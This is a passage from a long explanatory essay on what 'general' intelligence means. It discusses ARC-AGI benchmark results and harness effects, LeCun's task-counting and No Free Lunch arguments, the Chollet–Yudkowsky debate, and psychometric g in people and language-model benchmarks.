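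ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions. A player has to work out the controls and the goal, and plan how to reach it. According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, the first two versions measured "passive fluid intelligence", while the third tests whether an agent can adapt as it goes. It also measures efficiency directly, because its scores depend on how many actions a player takes.

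To set a human standard, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them completed it. ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore does not mean that each person could solve them all.

### The scores

AI systems improved slowly on the first version until 2024, when models that reason at length before answering appeared. They improved faster on ARC-AGI-2. In December 2025, the best commercial model verified by ARC Prize, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 37.6% of its puzzles at $2.20 each. The company Poetiq built a system on Gemini 3 Pro that repeatedly refined its own answers and solved 54% at $30 each. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4% by July 2026, along with 97.5% on the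 first version. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November.

Programs in the annual competition improved even faster. They must run without internet access, and the winners publish their code. The best program solved 24.03% of the secret ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in 2025 (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). In December 2026 the winner, Yi-Chia Chen of the Austrian Fields Model initiative, reached 91.25%, and three other teams passed 85%, according to Faisal (*ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

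Results on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the *harness*, the software that shows the model the game and carries out its moves. ARC Prize now publishes scores for two harnesses.

| Model | Date of result | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
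| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

### Why GPT-6 Astra got two scores

In the Standard harness, a model sees the game, chooses an action and keeps only the notes it decides to write down, losing the rest of its reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses features built by the model's developer to preserve the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condense the earlier part of a long game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with the adapter, while the cost of the run fell from about $26,000 to $19,000.

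About five weeks before Astra's launch, OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under official conditions, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six once it could keep its reasoning and condense old material. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out such settings to keep comparisons between companies fair. ARC Prize has since decided to publish both kinds of score.

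Memory seems to matter much more here than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The article also corrects TNW's earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because those scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement for models released within a few months of each other.

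The right score depends on the question. Comparing companies' models requires the same conditions for all of them, and ARC Prize says it believes a future AGI should succeed in the Standard harness. But the people who set the human standard could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. The adapter lets a system do the same, so it gives a fairer comparison of how well the system and a person learn.

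Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that some researchers attribute the high score to heavy prompt optimisation and to software that rival developers can't use. But the adapter's main advantage is ordinary memory, and Google's and Anthropic's models have since made similar gains with their own adapters. A third harness, in which Astra could also write and run code, gives a better reason for caution. For one maze game, Astra built a route-finder and a program that predicted where the guards would go. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, because its human players had no such help.

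### What a near-perfect score shows

With the adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer. The standard is the median number of actions among players who finished the level, so it excludes everyone who gave up. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing far more exploration than people even when they succeeded. It now says that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

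Astra had to discover the rules of the secret games by playing them, and it did. Nobody had published the games, so it is hard to explain this result as repetition of training data. The result is evidence on whether models can transfer what they know to unfamiliar problems, the question that divided Chen and colleagues from their critics.

The result doesn't show that Astra learns efficiently in Chollet's full sense. An action count covers only the experience a system gains during the test. It leaves out earlier experience, which for a person is some decades of ordinary life and for a language model is more text than anyone could read. The puzzles limit how much that knowledge helps, but developers can still train on similar ones. The 2025 competition winner relied heavily on artificial puzzles that its makers had generated for training. ARC Prize's own analysis, *ARC Prize 2025 refinement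 loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), found models that used the correct meanings of ARC's colour codes when nobody had mentioned them. Such a model has had practice that the formula ought to count.

ARC Prize describes the games as tightly bounded, with fixed rules and definite goals, and says they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. A near-perfect score therefore shows that a system learns this kind of task very well, but not how it would do as a trainee nurse or how much of the first week's training it would remember by the second.

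### The practical test, and whether the bar moves

Chollet has also offered a test of AGI that needs no formula. In December 2024, he wrote that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Shane Legg had described much the same test for cognitive tasks the year before. The test doesn't require a complete list of human abilities, because anyone who suspects that an AI lacks some ability can look for a task that shows it.

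Each version of ARC is an attempt to find such a gap, and each gap has closed faster than the last. The first lasted about five years. Models reached 90% on the second version within sixteen months and 99.9% on the third in less than six months, though on the third only with the adapter. From outside, this does look like moving the goalposts, because the organisers produce a harder test every time a machine passes.

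The charge is mostly unfair to ARC Prize, which said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that beating it would not be proof of AGI. The criterion has stayed the same since 2024, and applying it means looking for new tests that people find easy and machines find hard. But the criterion doesn't specify how much searching is enough. "No longer easy to find" could mean that one research team failed for a month or that the whole world failed for a decade. Without an agreed limit, a sceptic can always ask for more searching.

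The next version may abandon the criterion. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation hopes to launch in early 2027, will concentrate on an "invention gap", meaning tasks that need new ideas. The criterion will stay the same if ordinary people can do these tasks easily. If only unusually inventive people can, a machine's failure would show that it lacks unusual inventiveness, and ARC Prize really would have changed its standard.

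The criterion is also one-sided, because its users look only for tasks that people do easily and machines can't. If they looked for the reverse, they would soon find it in tasks such as multiplying two 100-digit numbers without pen and paper. LeCun would say this is his objection to treating the human range of abilities as general.

### LeCun's alternative

Goldfeder and colleagues propose the goal of Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which they measure by how quickly an agent acquires new skills and learns new tasks. They say it is closest to Chollet's definition, except that he uses the word "general" and measures against human intelligence. Programs that improve through self-play or large-scale search can overtake people without imitating them, so Goldfeder and colleagues consider human scores a useful reference only in the early stages.

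The resemblance is especially clear in ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which is the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Both definitions concern learning and cover everything people do, but SAI also requires the machine to end up better than people. A machine that learned everything to the same standard and at the same rate as people would therefore meet ARC Prize's definition but not LeCun's. Because ARC Prize requires human efficiency, a machine that surpassed people at everything after a million times as much practice would fail its definition, though it might meet LeCun's.

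Goldfeder and colleagues also argue for specialised machines, ending with the slogan that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the one that folds our laundry. This is hard to reconcile with SAI, because a system that can learn to beat people at *any* human task must be able to learn both. Their case for specialisation makes more sense as a claim about what happens after learning, when separate copies or parts of the system each concentrate on one job. Those copies or parts would be specialised, but the system that produced them would be about as general a learner as anyone has proposed.

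The metric has two problems. One is that "speed" could mean several things. Suppose the program that needed a hundred million games of chess played them in a day on thousands of processors, while the one that needed a hundred played one a day. The first learned about a hundred times faster in clock time, but the second needed a million times fewer games. Goldfeder and colleagues refer to speed when they define their metric, and to "speed and efficiency" under realistic limits on resources in their conclusion. They don't say which resources count, so it is unclear which of these two programs is closer to SAI.

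The other problem is that the word "useful" determines which tasks outside the human range count, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave it undefined. They mention economic value and social agreement as possible criteria, but call the choice "largely orthogonal" to their argument.

That may be true of their argument against AGI, but it isn't true of the metric. Suppose one learner needs 1 hour to master protein folding and 39 hours to master laundry, and another needs 10 hours for each. If the two tasks count equally, the first learner averages 20 hours and the second averages 10, so the second is faster. If protein folding counts nine times as much as laundry, the first learner's average falls to 4.8 hours while the second's stays at 10, so the first is faster. The choice of weights therefore determines which machine is closer to SAI, as it determined which agent was more intelligent in Legg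 and Hutter's formula.

Goldfeder and colleagues have a partial answer. For tasks humans can do, their definition requires a system to be able to learn *any* of them, so nobody has to weigh one task against another. But this only settles whether a system has reached the goal. No system has, and measuring how close each one has come still means averaging over some set of tasks. Chollet has the same difficulty, and his full formula includes a weight for the value of each task. He is more open about it because he names human intelligence as the standard, while Goldfeder and colleagues reject that standard in principle but define SAI with human performance as the level to beat.

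### Where the three positions meet

If "general" means able to learn, the positions of Hassabis, Chollet and LeCun come close together.

| | What the system must be able to learn | Under what limits |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's post of December 2025 | Anything computable | Enough time, memory and data |
| Chollet and ARC Prize | Any skill a human can acquire | As efficiently as a human |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Any human task, and useful tasks beyond those | As fast as possible, to a level above humans |

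All three treat learning as the mark of intelligence, and none denies that people are very good at it. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people can quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things". Chollet agrees with Hassabis that the word "general" suits people, though only in a limited sense, and with LeCun that human abilities have limits. Chollet measures how efficiently a system learns. Hassabis's condition of enough time, memory and data makes efficiency irrelevant, because with unlimited data a program that needs a hundred million games to learn is as good as one that needs a hundred.

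They still disagree about how well people learn outside the range that evolution prepared them for. ARC can't settle this because it includes only puzzles that people can solve. It is useful for finding things machines can't learn, but it can't show the limits of human learning.

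## What the mathematics shows about specialised minds

LeCun has offered two mathematical reasons to think that human minds are specialised. The first compares the number of tasks a brain could do with the number of all possible tasks. The second, which he and his co-authors use in their 2026 paper, is the No Free Lunch theorem, a result from the 1990s about how methods perform on average across all possible problems. If either were a proof, nobody would need to test people to find out whether their minds are specialised.

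### Counting the tasks a brain could do

Suppose a woman decides whether to take an umbrella by asking three yes-or-no questions: is it cloudy, does the forecast mention rain, and is she walking? The answers can combine in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. Her rule must give a decision for each combination, so there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 possible rules. Mathematicians call such a rule a Boolean function. With ten questions there are 1,024 combinations and 2<sup>1,024</sup> possible rules, a number 309 digits long. The number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits.

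LeCun applied the same arithmetic to the eye on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If each fibre is either active or inactive, recognising a pattern, such as a face, is a Boolean function with a million inputs. The number of such functions is 2 to the power 2<sup>1,000,000</sup>, and that exponent alone is 301,030 digits long. LeCun said the visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles sight, could compute only a tiny sliver of them.

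LeCun didn't put a figure on the sliver of functions the brain can compute, but a generous estimate is easy to work out. The whole brain has very roughly 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If 32 bits are enough to record the strength of each, there are at most 2 to the power 3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> ways to set them all, and so at most that many functions for the brain to compute. This exponent has 16 digits, while the exponent for the total number of possible functions has 301,030. LeCun is plainly right that the brain can compute only a sliver of them, and better estimates of the brain's size wouldn't change that.

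But every physical system, not just the brain, can compute only a vanishingly small share of the functions in LeCun's count. That includes any machine that met his own goal of SAI. A system able to carry out any rule someone chose would need at least one bit of memory for every combination of inputs. For 30 inputs that is about 134 megabytes, which any phone has. For 300 inputs it is about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> bits, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and a black-and-white picture 18 dots wide and 18 high has 324 inputs. A computer with a trillion times the brain's memory would raise the exponent in the number of functions it could compute from 16 digits to 28.

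LeCun has a good reply, that this is why nobody should call any finite mind general. Goldfeder and colleagues don't claim that SAI would be general, so they are at least consistent. But the reply changes the claim from one about people to one about the word "general". A hand surgeon is a specialist because a family doctor knows less about hands and more about the rest of medicine. On LeCun's count the surgeon, the doctor, a bee and a thermostat all score practically zero, so the count can't show which of them is specialised.

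### What the missing tasks are like

You could produce any of the 256 umbrella rules by tossing a coin for each of the eight combinations. Almost all the functions in LeCun's count are like rules made this way, with one toss for each of the 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible inputs. They have no pattern, so the only way to describe one is to list its answer for every input.

Kolmogorov complexity, the measure of program length that Legg and Hutter used to weight environments, makes this exact. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives a limit on how many lists have short programs. For a random list of 0s and 1s, the chance that any program at least 10 bits shorter than the list can produce it is at most 1 in 512. For a saving of 100 bits, the chance is less than 1 in 10<sup>29</sup>.

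The comparison reverses if we count only functions that someone could describe. Fewer than 2<sup>1,000,001</sup> functions have a description of a million bits or less, which is about 20,000 words of plain text. The brain's synapses have vastly more possible settings than that. The count therefore no longer shows that there are functions of this kind the brain can't compute. It also doesn't prove that a brain can compute all of them, since a brain with room for a description may still be unable to find it or run it.

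LeCun mentioned Kolmogorov complexity in 2019 and compared what people can't perceive to heat. Someone who measures a gas in a closed box learns its pressure and temperature but not the position and motion of every molecule. LeCun suggested that the molecules might be moving in a strongly structured way that people are "not wired to perceive". Such hidden structure is possible. A gas released from one corner of a box soon looks like any other gas. Yet if every molecule exactly reversed its motion, the gas would return to the corner, so its movements do contain a pattern. But no instrument that anyone could build would detect this pattern, so the inability to see it is hardly unique to humans.

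LeCun's other thought experiment from the same interview is a better argument, and it doesn't depend on the count. He says that if someone cut a baby's optic nerve and reconnected the million fibres in a random but fixed order, the child would never learn to see as well as other people. The visual cortex mostly connects nearby nerve cells, and signals from neighbouring points in the scene would now arrive far apart.

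The scrambled signal contains all the information in the normal one, and a list of which fibre went where would fit in about 2.3 megabytes. A computer could probably reconstruct much of that list by noticing which fibres tend to be active together, because neighbouring points in a scene usually look alike. If LeCun is right about the child, this is an orderly task that a machine could learn but the visual cortex could not. The cortex would then be specialised in the full sense, because the wiring that makes ordinary sight easy also makes scrambled sight hard.

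### The No Free Lunch theorem

The theorem that Goldfeder and colleagues cite is about searching. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, imagine a finite set of points, each with a value that a searcher learns only by looking there. The possible values are also finite in number. A search algorithm is any procedure that uses what it has found so far to choose the next point, and it never looks at the same point twice. For any two algorithms a<sub>1</sub> and a<sub>2</sub>, they prove that

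Σ<sub>f</sub> P(d | f, m, a<sub>1</sub>) = Σ<sub>f</sub> P(d | f, m, a<sub>2</sub>)

Here f is a function that gives every point its value, and the sum covers all such functions. The algorithm visits m points, d is the list of values it finds, in order, and P is the probability that it finds exactly that list. If every f is equally likely, both algorithms are equally likely to find any given list, so they perform equally well on average by any measure that uses only those values. A method that always moves towards higher values is then no better on average at finding the highest point than one that always moves towards lower values, or one that picks points at random.

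An example with three boxes shows why. Each box is either empty or holds a prize, and a searcher may open two. The searcher can follow one of two rules, and both start with box 1. A searcher following the *cluster rule* assumes that prizes lie together, and so opens box 2 next if box 1 held a prize, and box 3 if it didn't. A searcher following the *spread rule* assumes that prizes lie apart and does the opposite.

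| Boxes 1, 2 and 3 | Prizes found by the cluster rule | Prizes found by the spread rule |
|---|---|---|
| empty, empty, empty | 0 | 0 |
| empty, empty, prize | 1 | 0 |
| empty, prize, empty | 0 | 1 |
| empty, prize, prize | 1 | 1 |
| prize, empty, empty | 1 | 1 |
| prize, empty, prize | 1 | 2 |
| prize, prize, empty | 2 | 1 |
| prize, prize, prize | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **8** | **8** |

If all eight arrangements are equally likely, each rule finds one prize on average, because the contents of box 1 are no clue to boxes 2 and 3. The cluster rule finds more prizes in two arrangements and the spread rule finds more in two others. This fits Wolpert and Macready's loose summary in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search* that an algorithm's wins over another are exactly balanced by its losses. But if prizes always come in neighbouring pairs, so that only "empty, prize, prize" and "prize, prize, empty"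 occur, and they are equally likely, the cluster rule finds 1.5 prizes on average and the spread rule finds 1.

A similar theorem covers learning from examples. Goldblum and colleagues credit it to David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer, who proved in the 1990s that every learner gets 50% of unseen yes-or-no cases right on average across all possible ways of labelling them. A radiologist would do no better than a coin toss on this average, because it includes worlds where tumours could look like anything. The website *No Free Lunch Theorems* describes Wolpert's theorem as extending David Hume's doubts about learning from experience, and as calling the whole of science into question. Anyone who thinks the theorem disproves general intelligence in people should therefore have equal doubts about chemistry.

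Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem against definitions of AGI that cover everything computable. They are right that no single method is best for every problem. But Legg and Hutter's definition, the main one of this kind, gives simple environments more weight, and the theorem doesn't apply to such weightings. Goldfeder and colleagues also restate the theorem in terms of energy, saying that a system with finite energy for infinitely many tasks would have almost none left for each. This is a separate argument, because Wolpert and Macready's proof doesn't involve energy. The energy argument also assumes that a system uses separate energy for each task, but learning arithmetic is also part of learning bookkeeping and physics.

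### Why real problems are different

Wolpert and Macready say it is certainly true that the problems people work on aren't spread evenly across all possible problems. But they argue that structure in these problems doesn't help unless someone knows what it is and chooses an algorithm that suits it. They add that equal weighting isn't an unusual case, because all algorithms also do equally well when averaged over every possible way of weighting the problems.

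This is a fair warning that a learning method needs assumptions that fit its problems. It is much less of a problem for brains, which evolved in one particular world and only had to suit that one. The cluster rule only works where prizes lie together, and an animal whose ancestors found food in such a world for millions of years is likely to use something like it. How general a mind can be depends on how many real problems share the same structure. If each had its own, a mind would need a separate set of assumptions for every one.

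Goldblum and colleagues argue that much of the structure is shared. They begin with their own No Free Lunch theorem. If the correct answers in a large data set are random, then almost certainly no program of limited size can predict them noticeably better than chance. The proof relies on the fact that random answers can't be compressed. A program that predicted them well would make compression possible, because storing the program and a list of its mistakes would take less space than storing all the answers.

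The correct answers to real problems can often be compressed. Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks to sort photographs and to classify rows in tables of data, then used the trained networks to compress the correct answers. For most of the tables, the compressed version was much shorter than the plain list of answers. For the photographs, they could rule out with extremely high confidence that the answers were random.

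Goldblum and colleagues also tested a convolutional network, the type for which LeCun is best known, on data that doesn't suit it. The wiring of these networks suits pictures because it treats neighbouring pixels as related. They turned tables on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays into pictures, with one pixel for each column, so neighbouring pixels had no special connection. The network still predicted well, and they could explain most of its accuracy by the simplicity of the solution it found. The test is a rough version of LeCun's scrambled eye, but a table has far fewer columns than an eye has fibres, so the result doesn't show that the child would cope.

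Language models seem to favour simplicity too. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas. For example, (2 + i) × i, where i is the position counted from 0, gives 0, 3, 8, 15. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, gave a sequence exponentially lower probability as the shortest formula for it grew longer, and the effect was stronger in larger versions of the model. Even untrained GPT-2 networks, whose settings were random, produced simple repeating patterns much more often than complicated ones.

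A single automatic procedure can choose a suitable method for each new problem, provided that one of the methods it tries suits the problem, although people often cite No Free Lunch to argue that an expert has to choose. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that a program could try 100 million methods on 20,000 test examples and keep the best. With more than 99% certainty, that method's error rate on new examples would be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate on the test examples.

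Their evidence is limited because people collected these data sets to answer questions they cared about, and LeCun would expect human assumptions to work there. A preference for simplicity also doesn't guarantee success on every simple problem. Goldblum and colleagues point out that transformers, the networks behind GPT-3, do a fixed amount of computation for each input and have failed on some simple problems with a nested structure. Structure makes learning possible, but some structure is too well hidden for any practical learner to find. For example, a small program could exactly reproduce the text produced by a good cipher with a short secret key, but a codebreaker without the key sees only noise.

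### Chollet and Yudkowsky in 2017

Chollet made LeCun's argument two years before he published his measure of intelligence. In a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines rapidly improve their own intelligence, he wrote that there is "no such thing as 'general' intelligence". He cited the No Free Lunch theorem as proof, and added that octopus intelligence is specialised in being an octopus and human intelligence in being human.

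Yudkowsky's reply, which MIRI published that December, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who called the theorem trivial and said that using it to draw conclusions about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign". Yudkowsky then points out that anyone who assumed equal weights could never learn anything from experience. If all sequences of coin tosses are equally likely, tails still has a 50% chance after a thousand heads in a row, because a thousand heads and then a tail is exactly as likely as 1,001 heads. On that assumption, Chollet's observation that all known intelligent systems are specialised would be no guide to the next one.

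Yudkowsky also argues that a flexible method loses little even where there is nothing to learn. The standard score for a prediction is its surprise, log<sub>2</sub>(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the predictor gave to what actually happened. Lower scores are better. Over 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, someone who always says 50% scores exactly 1,000 bits. Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of heads from the tosses so far, scores about 1,004 on average, or 4 bits worse. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, always saying 50% still scores 1,000, but Laplace's rule scores about 846, or 154 bits better.

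Chollet had also asked whether a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus would learn to use its eight limbs. Yudkowsky accepts that the part of the brain that controls movement might be too narrow for that. But he expects that people at a control console could learn to steer an octopus-like robot, as they learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, or could train a program to do it. The same answer applies to LeCun's scrambled eye. The child might never see properly, but an adult with a recording of the signals and a computer could try to unscramble them. The visual cortex would then be specialised without the whole person being so, unless help from a computer doesn't count.

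By 2019 Chollet no longer flatly denied that general intelligence exists, but he kept the more defensible part of his 2017 argument, that intelligence makes sense only in relation to some set of problems. Yudkowsky did not object to this, as long as Chollet accepted that some sets of problems are much broader than others in the real world.

### Which orderly problems people handle badly

Random tasks, which no mind can learn, make up nearly all of LeCun's count and nearly all of the average in the No Free Lunch theorem. His claim is stronger when limited to orderly tasks that people do badly and another system could do well. At the summit in India in February 2026, according to Hindustan Times, he named route planning, chess and solving equations as things at which computers excel and people are terrible.

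All three tasks have short descriptions. A child can understand the problem of finding the shortest round trip for a delivery driver with 20 stops, but there are about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> possible trips. People understand these problems and wrote the programs that solve them, but they do badly at the tasks themselves because they have to keep exact track of a great many steps. LeCun's examples therefore show that people are slow and forgetful, which Hassabis allows for when he adds "given enough time and memory". The examples are weak evidence for LeCun's bolder claim of 2019, that there are tasks people can't imagine.

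A better candidate would be a pattern that a machine uses reliably but people can't learn to use even after years of looking at examples. Predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence may come close. Programs now do it well and biologists can't do it by eye, although people posed the problem.

A test on tasks chosen without regard to human interests could compare how well people and machines handle the number sequences that Goldblum and colleagues generated as the formulas get longer. If people simply failed sooner than machines, the likely explanation would be limited memory. If people failed on some very simple sequences but managed more complicated ones, that would look much more like specialisation. But these formulas use only addition, multiplication and whole-number division, which most people practise at school, so a fair test would also need sequences built from operations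 that nobody teaches.

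## Whether abilities reduce to a single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that no single scale of intelligence covers both people and machines. Many writers on AI assume such a scale, with "narrow" programs below people, AGI level with them and superintelligence far above.

### Objections to the ladder

Chilson and Schwitzgebel first question "human level" as a point on the scale. The standard keeps shifting, because people stop treating an achievement such as chess as a sign of intelligence once machines manage it. It is also vague, because nobody has settled how to weigh a system's strengths against its weaknesses. A researcher could list every kind of task, weight each one and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, but a colleague could choose equally sensible weights and get a very different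 number. Using humans as the standard is also hard to justify. Apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, and nobody uses them as the standard.

They also doubt that the ladder measures any real quantity. They see no reason to treat making out the shapes of objects in a cluttered room and solving a word puzzle as amounts of the same thing, though both take a great deal of processing. They keep the phrase "general intelligence" for the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments by using information. This is close to Legg and Hutter's definition without the formula. On their view, every mind has some general intelligence, but in so many separate respects that no way of adding them up is more correct than the others.

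Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to have "strange intelligence", meaning a pattern of strengths and weaknesses unlike the human one. They think it is the strangest yet, less familiar to people than a dog's intelligence or even an octopus's. For example, researchers can alter a picture so slightly that no person sees a difference, yet an image-recognition program that had labelled it correctly now gets it wrong. Critics take such mistakes as proof that the program understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel answer that optical illusions fool people, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. They warn both sides against judging whether a system has general intelligence from a single result, whether a bizarre failure or a high IQ score.

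Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a chess program is narrower than a person "by almost any plausible metric", so the choice of weights makes no difference for that comparison. How often it does make a difference depends on how strongly abilities are correlated. If people who are good at one thing are usually good at the rest, any sensible average will rank them in nearly the same order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel recognise this, saying that a single scale loses a lot of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak". Their evidence that the correlations are weak in people comes from the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued that people have several separate intelligences.

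### How psychologists find g

The largest body of evidence on human test scores points the other way. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists have since found the same in many cultures. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) put the average correlation between different human tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no such connection and 1 means that scores rise together perfectly. Spearman proposed that a single quantity, g, underlies performance on all of them, and g forms the top layer of the CHC theory that Hendrycks and colleagues used.

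Suppose a thousand people take tests of vocabulary, memory and pattern-finding, and every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5. A psychologist first rescales the scores so that each test has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, which makes the total variance 3. The next step is to find the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from person to person. The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, or the sum could grow without limit. The three tests are interchangeable in this example, so the best weights are equal, at 1/√3 each. The variance of the weighted sum is then

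(1 + 1 + 1 + 6 × 0.5) / 3 = 2

The three 1s are the variances of the tests, and 6 × 0.5 is the three pairwise correlations, each counted twice. This weighted sum is the *first principal component*, a single number for each person that captures two thirds of the tests' total variance of 3.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because one number could capture a third of the variance even if the tests were unrelated. The share also depends on the number of tests, and falls to 55% with ten tests that all correlate at 0.5. A related method, factor analysis, sets aside the part of each score that no other test shares. With this method, g accounts for 50% of the total variance on the same three tests, which is all of the variance they share. A percentage for g therefore means little unless the researcher also gives the method and the number of tests.

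According to Ilić and Gignac, g usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance in people's test scores, while Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives 40% to 60%. Krakauer also cites research in which g scores from separately designed sets of tests correlated above 0.95, and evidence that g predicts education, health and performance at work. So two reasonable researchers using such tests will not rank people very differently. But ordinary mental tests mostly leave out grasping objects and responding to emotional cues, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention, and Robert Sternberg has long argued that the tests neglect practical and creative ability.

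### The same correlations without a common cause

Krakauer separates *psychometric g*, the statistical pattern of correlations, from *psychological g*, a single mental capacity that would explain it. The pattern is well established, but whether the capacity exists is disputed, because quite different arrangements can produce exactly the same correlations.

Suppose memory, attention and visual skill are uncorrelated. Repeating a phone number takes memory and attention, spotting the differences between two pictures takes attention and visual skill, and redrawing a picture from memory takes memory and visual skill. Each pair of tests shares one ability, so if each test weights its two abilities equally, the correlation between any two tests is 0.5. The first principal component then accounts for two thirds of the variance, even though no ability is used in all three tests. A person's g score,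 taken from that component, is the total of three uncorrelated abilities.

Godfrey Thomson suggested an explanation of this sort in 1916. In 2016, the psychologists Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway published a related one, *process overlap theory*. They propose that mental tests draw on overlapping sets of processes, some of which, such as the control of attention, are used in a great many tests.

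Han van der Maas and colleagues offered a different explanation in 2006, the *mutualism model*, in which abilities start out separate and help one another grow. A child with a large vocabulary follows stories more easily, and remembering more stories teaches the child new words. In a simplified version with three abilities, each one ends up at its own starting level plus a fifth of the combined final level of the other two. A child who starts 9 points above average in vocabulary and at average in the other two will finish 10 points above average in vocabulary and 2.5 points above in each of the others. If children's starting levels are unrelated, the final levels of any two abilities will have a correlation of 0.5.

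Experiments could distinguish a single cause from overlap or mutualism, which scores collected on one day can't do. If vocabulary lessons also improved children's memory, that would be evidence for mutualism. If training attention helped only the tests that need attention, that would favour overlap over a single cause. Either way, g would still help predict how people do, just as a stock-market index is useful even though it doesn't raise the price of any share.

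### Differences between people and the parts of one mind

Psychologists calculate g from differences between people, so it is weak evidence about how any one mind works. More expensive cars tend to have stronger engines, better brakes and quieter cabins, so a single factor would account for much of the variation in ratings of all three. But the engine and the brakes are separate parts, and either can fail while the other works. Similarly, a brain injury can leave someone unable to form new memories but still able to reason and use a wide vocabulary.

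The method can also miss a capacity that is single. Deutsch, for example, believes that all people have the same ability to explain things. If he is right, that ability contributes nothing to g, because g is calculated from differences between people. The strength of g therefore can't confirm or refute the universal capacity that Hassabis and Deutsch describe.

The g factor also doesn't imply that anyone's abilities are high or broad. Ilić and Gignac point out that psychologists find it at every level of human ability. They take up a proposal that "artificial general intelligence" should mean the same pattern of correlations among the scores of AI systems, so a set of mediocre systems could show it as clearly as a set of brilliant ones. This is a legitimate use of the term, but nearly everyone else in the dispute over AGI means something different by it.

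Researchers have also reported a g factor in mice, orangutans, dogs and deer, and in 2017 Judith Burkart and colleagues extended the argument about its causes to many species. If these reports are right, a mouse that does well on one test tends to do well on others, which is hard to reconcile with Premack's claim that each animal ability serves a single goal or activity. But mice still can't learn algebra, and comparing mice with each other doesn't put them on a scale with deer, because that would require tests that suit both.

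### One strong factor in AI benchmarks

Several researchers have applied these methods to language models, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. After removing near-copies, Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models from a public leaderboard on 12 tests of subjects such as law, history and mathematics. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), an Oxford master's thesis, analysed 4,395 models on 19 kinds of puzzle, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a general factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Krakauer had complete results for only 19 models on five benchmarks, but those models included commercial systems such as GPT-4.

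| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% of all variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the variance that tests share |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of all variance |

The largest factor in these three studies looks stronger than human g, partly for ordinary reasons. Ilić and Gignac note that many benchmarks have hundreds or thousands of questions, that models don't get tired or distracted, and that none of their tests covered spatial ability. The average correlation between their tests was 0.73. Among the six shortest tests it fell to 0.63, still higher than the average in people.

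Not every study has found a single factor. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts these results with a 2023 study by Ryan Burnell and others, which found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. That study covered only 29 models, and Kearns reports that its three-factor model fitted the data worse than social scientists normally accept.

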